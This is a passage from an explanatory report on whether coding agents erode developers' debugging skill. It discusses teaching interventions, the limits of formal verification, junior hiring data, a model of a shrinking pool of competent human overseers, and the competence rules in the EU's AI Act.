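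Students who had to find planted errors reported more frustration than those with the ordinary assistant, averaging 73 against 47 on a 100-point scale. The Auckland students were more positive about planted bugs, perhaps because they usually faced one small fault at a time. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, some participants found it confusing to face several errors at once, and others took the corrections from the tool's hints.

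A later experiment found a much larger effect. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web page for course enrolment. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model behind an "Explanation Gate". The last group had to explain why each piece of AI-written code worked before inserting it. A second model graded the explanation from 1 to 5 and withheld the code until the score reached 3, which took 2.4 attempts on average.

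The experimenter then switched off the AI and broke each participant's program by removing `await` from database calls and deleting the code that handled failed enrolments. A newly added course now appeared on the screen but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the program.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build the program | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
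| Score for the program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the damage | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 15 minutes and was followed by many more successful repairs. Because the groups were so small, the true difference between the two AI groups could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points, but even 14 points would matter.

It is less clear how far the benefit extends. The gate's questions repeatedly covered how the code handled "state updates", which was what the damage broke. People who had just explained the purpose of `await` had in effect practised for the test. They were also repairing their own program, minutes after building it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested new tasks and found no significant gain, so people may learn one program well from the gate without getting much better at debugging others. That would still be useful to a team that has to maintain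 the program.

In the unrestricted group, the six people who managed the repair had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. The six had chosen to do what the gate required, but they may also have been better programmers to begin with, so this comparison does not show that asking for explanations caused their success. At first, 72% of the people who faced the gate found it annoying or an obstacle. One admitted planning to click and move on before the gate made them realize "I didn't actually know why the state was updating".

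### Optional lessons for working developers

Professional developers may not tolerate a gate, so *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes something they can ignore. The paper's concern is "Knowledge Debt", which builds up as an agent makes changes the developer does not fully understand. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts in code that take more work to fix later. Knowledge Debt likewise goes unnoticed until somebody has to work on the code without the agent.

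Their system, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent. Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consulting company Accenture, illustrate it with payment software that has to resend a message when delivery fails:

1. The developer asks the agent to fix the retries. The agent replaces a fixed retry rule with one that waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay.
2. The agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it is.
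3. SHIELD picks out concepts from this record and compares them with a map of what the developer seems to know. It drops concepts that are trivial or familiar.
4. It puts a question about the main idea behind the change in a queue, which the developer can open at any time.
5. The developer's answer shows partial understanding, so SHIELD writes a short lesson. This could explain, for example, that the random delay stops many programs from retrying at the same moment and overloading the server again.
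6. After the lesson, SHIELD asks another question and updates the map.

With SHIELD, the agent still makes the repair within its own loop, but the developer gets a second chance to learn from it. The lessons depend on the agent's own account of its work, so if an agent replaced `trio.sleep(2)` with `time.sleep(2)` and recorded a confident reason, SHIELD could teach the developer the agent's mistake.

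Developers could also leave the queue unopened, as students in American college courses did with 28% of their autograder feedback. Mehra and colleagues had a working prototype and encouraging comments from other colleagues when they published the design, but they had not yet run a user study.

Some commercial assistants already offer a simpler version. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two settings for Claude Code. In the Explanatory style, the agent adds short notes explaining its choices. In the Learning style, it also stops at some real design decisions, explains what to consider, and leaves a few lines for the developer to write. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* gives the usual length as five to ten lines.

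The Learning style gives developers practice in writing code, but its description does not mention showing them failing tests, so the agent can keep fixing its own errors. Anthropic acknowledges that a style is only an instruction and that nothing enforces it. A style also does not change the responses of most subagents, the helpers to which Claude can delegate part of a job. Developers can write their own styles, and one could tell the agent to show each unexpected test failure and wait for the developer to guess the cause. That would be closer to fixing the code by hand, though the developer would have to want the interruptions.

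Teams can also put the check into code review. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects practitioners' accounts of losing track of AI-written code, recommends using review as a "comprehension gate", where the team merges a change only once the person submitting it can explain it. This requires reviewers to ask about reasoning and assumptions, because code can behave correctly even when nobody understands it. One practitioner adds that a plausible explanation from an AI may not produce lasting understanding, so pasting in the agent's explanation would defeat the purpose.

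### Time costs and missing tests

The methods differ in how much of the repair they return to people, and in how much anyone has measured.

| Method | Effect on the three routes | Cost in time | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Encourage repair by hand and make passing the error on a dead end | Not reported | None |
| AI-explained error messages | Keep repair by hand, but the AI does some of the diagnosis | Little or none | None |
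| Debugging aids | Keep repair by hand, but the tool helps locate the fault | Not reported | No learning gain reported |
| Lead-and-reveal, trace-and-predict | Leave the routes alone and add work before the person gets the code | About 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as with an ordinary assistant | Same session, no significant gain |
| Explanation Gate | Leaves the routes alone and adds an explanation before the person can insert the code | About 15 minutes on a 50-minute job | Immediately afterwards, large gain on people's own programs |
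| SHIELD | Keeps repair inside the agent's loop and adds optional lessons | Not measured | None |
| Claude Code's Learning style | Keeps repair inside the agent's loop and leaves some new code to the developer | Longer replies and the time to write a few lines | None cited by Anthropic |

None of these trials tested how people performed without help on a later day. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) similarly reports that no study has traced which practices prevent working developers from losing understanding.

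For now, teachers have better reason to use these methods than employers do. Teachers can set aside the time, choose faults that illustrate a concept and require everyone to take part. An employer who makes a gate compulsory delays every change, including those an experienced developer has nothing to learn from. If the gate is optional, the developers who most need it may be the first to switch it off. A reasonable compromise would be to require explanations only for unfamiliar or critical code, and to check some weeks later whether the same developers can find a new fault in that code without the agent.

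## Whether enough competent human overseers will be trained

Industrial engineers faced a version of this problem decades before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where computers had taken over routine control. The operators who used to run the process by hand now watched it and stepped in when something went wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and Bainbridge gave two reasons why operators would lack it. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The knowledge needed to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault also "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", so classroom teaching alone cannot supply it. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and later operators would not have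 that background. Because an emergency demands more skill than normal operation, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Close watching is a poor substitute for skill. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a developer can approve an agent's tenth command without reading it.

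The comparison is limited because the skills the operators lost included physical timing, which debugging does not need. A plant operator may also have only minutes to act, while a developer can usually study a faulty program for hours, unless a live service has failed.

Applied to coding agents, the argument has four premises:

1. Overseeing AI-written software takes skill in reading code and finding the causes of failures.
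2. People get that skill largely by working on failures themselves.
3. Coding agents take much of that work away.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four are true, there will gradually be too few competent overseers, people who can judge whether AI-written code does what it should and find out why when it does not.

### How much debugging oversight will require

People may not need to debug much if machine verifiers become good enough. Proof checkers are the most promising of these. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

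The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 MB. They address whether each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. During the project, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

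Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker verifies them. Stronger verifiers reduce the need for humans to debug crashes from memory errors, since developers don't need to know how to trace an error that cannot occur.

However, a program can be wrong without crashing. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could satisfy the same kind of proof. Keles argues that people should therefore name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The definitions behind a proof also need review. In this project they include a model of how the processor and Linux behave, and a mistake in that model could undermine every proof that depends on it.

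Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give examples of how this review can fail in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if experts are needed, but readers can check one of their examples with school algebra. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the step into formal logic and declared *x* a natural number. No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false answer. A reviewer would have to notice that the formal statement assumes *x* is a natural number to catch the error.

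In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced something close to the textbook version of the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

The faulty Trio program poses the same problem. An agent could prove that `time.sleep(2)` pauses for two seconds, but only someone who thinks of the other tasks will also require that they keep running.

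Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that people could do this thinking once for many programs. A person writes a generator that produces the specification for each task of a certain kind, so the human work stays the same however much code the AI writes. The demonstration translated material from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. This is a favourable case because the original determines what the translation should mean, whereas a new payment feature has no original to compare it with.

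Most software relies on tests, and passing them is weaker evidence than a proof. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most had passed the automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed. This estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

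Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Noticing those flaws takes knowledge of the project but no debugging. The newest models in the comparison dated from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a person normally would. Newer agents that can respond to reviewers may do much better. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects can reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change.

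The skills an overseer needs depend somewhat on how good the verifiers are. Where proofs do most of the checking, the overseer has to read formal statements, know what users need, and imagine a wrong program that would still satisfy the specification. Where tests do most of the checking, the overseer also has to read changes in context and trace failures to their causes. Imagining a wrong program probably takes experience of how programs go wrong, so better verifiers may change the skill overseers need more than they remove the need for it.

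People who can make such judgements are already scarce in software security. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an Anthropic model flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, and Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the work. About 91% of the reviewed flaws were real. Some project owners may therefore eventually accept the model's reports unchecked, but they would still need someone to judge the repairs.

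### Whether the skill comes from failures, and whether agents remove them

Research on error management training, Schooler and Anderson's LISP experiments, and Shen and Tamkin's debugging scores suggest that people learn to debug by dealing with failures. But the children who learned Python with Codex encountered fewer errors and did no worse later. No experiment has followed people from their first job until they can oversee others' code, so nobody knows how much of that skill comes from repairing faults and how much from reading code or talking to colleagues.

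People can also lose skills they already have, and a study of doctors in Poland gives some idea of how fast that might happen. The doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies when they got an AI system that marked adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, on the live video. They had the system only on some days. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, a relative fall of about a fifth.

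The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Its authors suggest that people who regularly use such tools become less motivated and less focused without them. If so, the doctors may still have had the skill and could quickly return to their earlier performance by concentrating harder. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, wants more studies to confirm the effect.

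The comparison with programming is also loose. Spotting a growth in moving video takes seconds and depends on attention, while finding a bug takes longer and the developer can run the program again. The doctors had also learned their skill before AI arrived, but the argument about overseers is mainly about beginners.

Lenharo also describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. These tasks are a closer parallel to debugging because they depended on knowledge rather than quick perception.

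Agents take away some practice, though not all of it. In a European survey by the job board DevITJobs, 45% of respondents wrote half or less of their code themselves, and 59% always verified what AI produced (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*). In the chat logs, developers also still notice wrong behaviour on the screen.

Coding agents now fix easy faults, such as a missing `await` or a failing login test, and leave developers the ones they could not repair or did not notice. Bainbridge predicted this for industrial plants, where automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An experienced developer may learn a lot from a difficult fault, but a beginner who has never fixed an easy one may not know where to start, and may hand it to a senior colleague or another agent.

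### Junior hiring

A person who never gets a first programming job misses the practice altogether. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had remained stable.

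The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses a simpler measure, by which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

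Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. This pattern fits the idea that AI is replacing entry-level work, but it could have other causes. Interest rates rose after 2022, employers changed their minds about remote work, and demand for graduates may have weakened for unrelated reasons. The table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each.

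| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education may explain about half. With all three adjustments, the difference is no longer statistically significant and could range from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. The education result could mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

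Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not treat the gap as an estimate of AI's effect in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They point out that jobs more and less exposed to AI already followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This does not rule out a loss of future overseers, because a computer science graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job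 in a shop is not unemployed.

Neither study is mainly about programmers, so the 19% figure is not an estimate for junior developers. The payroll gap persists when computer occupations are left out, which suggests that a slump in technology hiring did not cause it. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related posts, while young developers' employment fell by 20%. In the DevITJobs survey, 49% of respondents thought AI made it harder for juniors to compete and 28% thought it made it easier. These are opinions, and even more respondents (77%) complained that entry-level jobs demand too much experience, a complaint that probably predates coding agents.

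### Why employers might stop training

The economists Garicano and Rayo (2025) model apprenticeship as a trade in which novices do routine work in exchange for training. If AI can do that work cheaply, novices have less to offer, and the arrangement by which juniors learn from seniors could break down.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. A junior developer costs a company $80,000 a year in pay and $30,000 in senior colleagues' time, and does routine work worth $100,000. The company loses $10,000 a year on the training, which it can recover if the junior stays and becomes a good senior. If an agent can then do the same work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, and the yearly loss rises to $90,000. The company might accept that loss if it could be sure of keeping the developer, but trained developers can leave for competitors, so each company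 has a reason to let others do the training.

AI can also give companies more reason to train developers. If a senior developer with agents produces far more than before, a trained developer is worth more, and a company may be willing to spend more to train one. How much training companies do depends on which effect is larger.

In Ide's (2025) model of the effect across generations, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but people who would have learned by doing those tasks alongside experts become less skilled, which can slow growth for decades. AI assistants that give novices access to expertise can offset part of this loss, though they can also weaken the incentive to learn by practice. Both models show how a shortage could arise even if every employer acts sensibly, but they are not evidence that one is happening.

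### How a shortage could stay hidden

A simple model shows why a decline in training could go unnoticed for years. Suppose 1,000 people enter the profession each year, half of them become competent overseers, and 5% of the competent people leave each year. Then:

pool next year = 0.95 × pool this year + newly competent people

With 500 people joining each year and 5% leaving, the pool stops changing size at 10,000, when 500 people also leave each year.

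If agents take away so much practice that only 35% of entrants become competent, the pool gains 350 people a year and drifts towards 7,000, the size at which 350 people (5%) also leave each year. After *t* years it contains 7,000 + 3,000 × 0.95ᵗ people. It falls by only 1.5% in the first year, and after ten years it still has nearly 8,800 people. About 6,000 of them became competent before the change, and they keep the pool large, much as former manual operators kept the plants Bainbridge described running.

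The table adds two possibilities. In one, employers also hire a fifth fewer entrants. In the other, skills fade, so another 2% of the pool stop being competent each year. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 35% become competent | 8,800 | 8,100 | 7,000 |
| 35% become competent, 800 entrants | 8,200 | 7,200 | 5,600 |
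| 35% become competent, 7% leave or lose the skill | 7,400 | 6,200 | 5,000 |

An employer who sees the pool shrink by about 1% a year could easily blame the economy. In reality the decline would show up later than in the model, which assumes that people become competent in the year they enter. If becoming competent takes five years, and people already in training are unaffected, the pool does not shrink for the first five years.

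Recovery would also be slow. If training returned to normal after ten years, the pool would still be only about 9,300 a decade later. If we waited for a visible shortage to find out whether the argument is right, the shortage would therefore take years to fix. In the model, the number of people who become competent each year immediately falls by 30%, so testing how well recent entrants work without AI would reveal the problem much sooner than counting senior developers.

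The model does not show how many overseers the world will need. Better proof checkers might make 7,000 people more than enough, or a large increase in AI-written software might make 10,000 too few.

### Ways to replace the lost practice

The claim that nothing replaces practice is the easiest of the four to prove wrong, because employers can decide to keep some of it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A software team could do the same by setting aside some faults each week for juniors to diagnose before an agent touches them. Someone has to choose faults that teach a concept, because diagnosing missing brackets would waste this time.

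Some managers rely on senior colleagues instead. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Adrian Harwood, who leads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, never gives juniors a project to do alone. Seniors review juniors' code, including AI-written code, and point out problems that the juniors lack the experience to see. This resembles the experiments in which students learned from someone else's failure and then got an explanation. It also takes up seniors' time, so it works best while there are still plenty of seniors.

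Where hands-on control is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators, but noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Training should therefore teach general strategies, because learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. Software teams have an advantage over plant operators because they can practise on a copy of the real program instead of a simulation. A team can restore the version that contained an old bug and let a junior look for it with the real tests. Agents' session records could supply new cases every day. The tools that plant bugs for students work similarly, though none of their trials tested whether people could find faults unaided weeks later.

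Certification could show employers who can debug, though it would not teach the skill. Candidates would have to work without an agent on an unfamiliar program containing a fault that no check reports. They would also have to retake the exam periodically, since skills fade. US aviation rules already require recent practice, generally barring pilots from carrying passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. People might learn to pass a software exam and little else, a risk that British Columbia's teachers saw with their autograder.

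All these measures take time now and bring benefits only years later, possibly to another employer. Companies in the position that Garicano and Rayo describe will tend to do too little of them unless customers, insurers or the law give them a reason to do more.

### The competence rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will soon require organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 will require providers to design such a system so that these people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stop it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

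The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it writes software. If an agent writes a program that uses AI to screen job applicants, an employer who uses the program will need a competent person to oversee the screening. Article 26 does not extend that requirement to the developer who accepted the agent's code.

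The Act also sets no exam or minimum amount of practice, so it leaves open how much competence is enough. An employer might try to comply by providing a training course. According to Bainbridge, people taught only in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of the material or remember it when something goes wrong.
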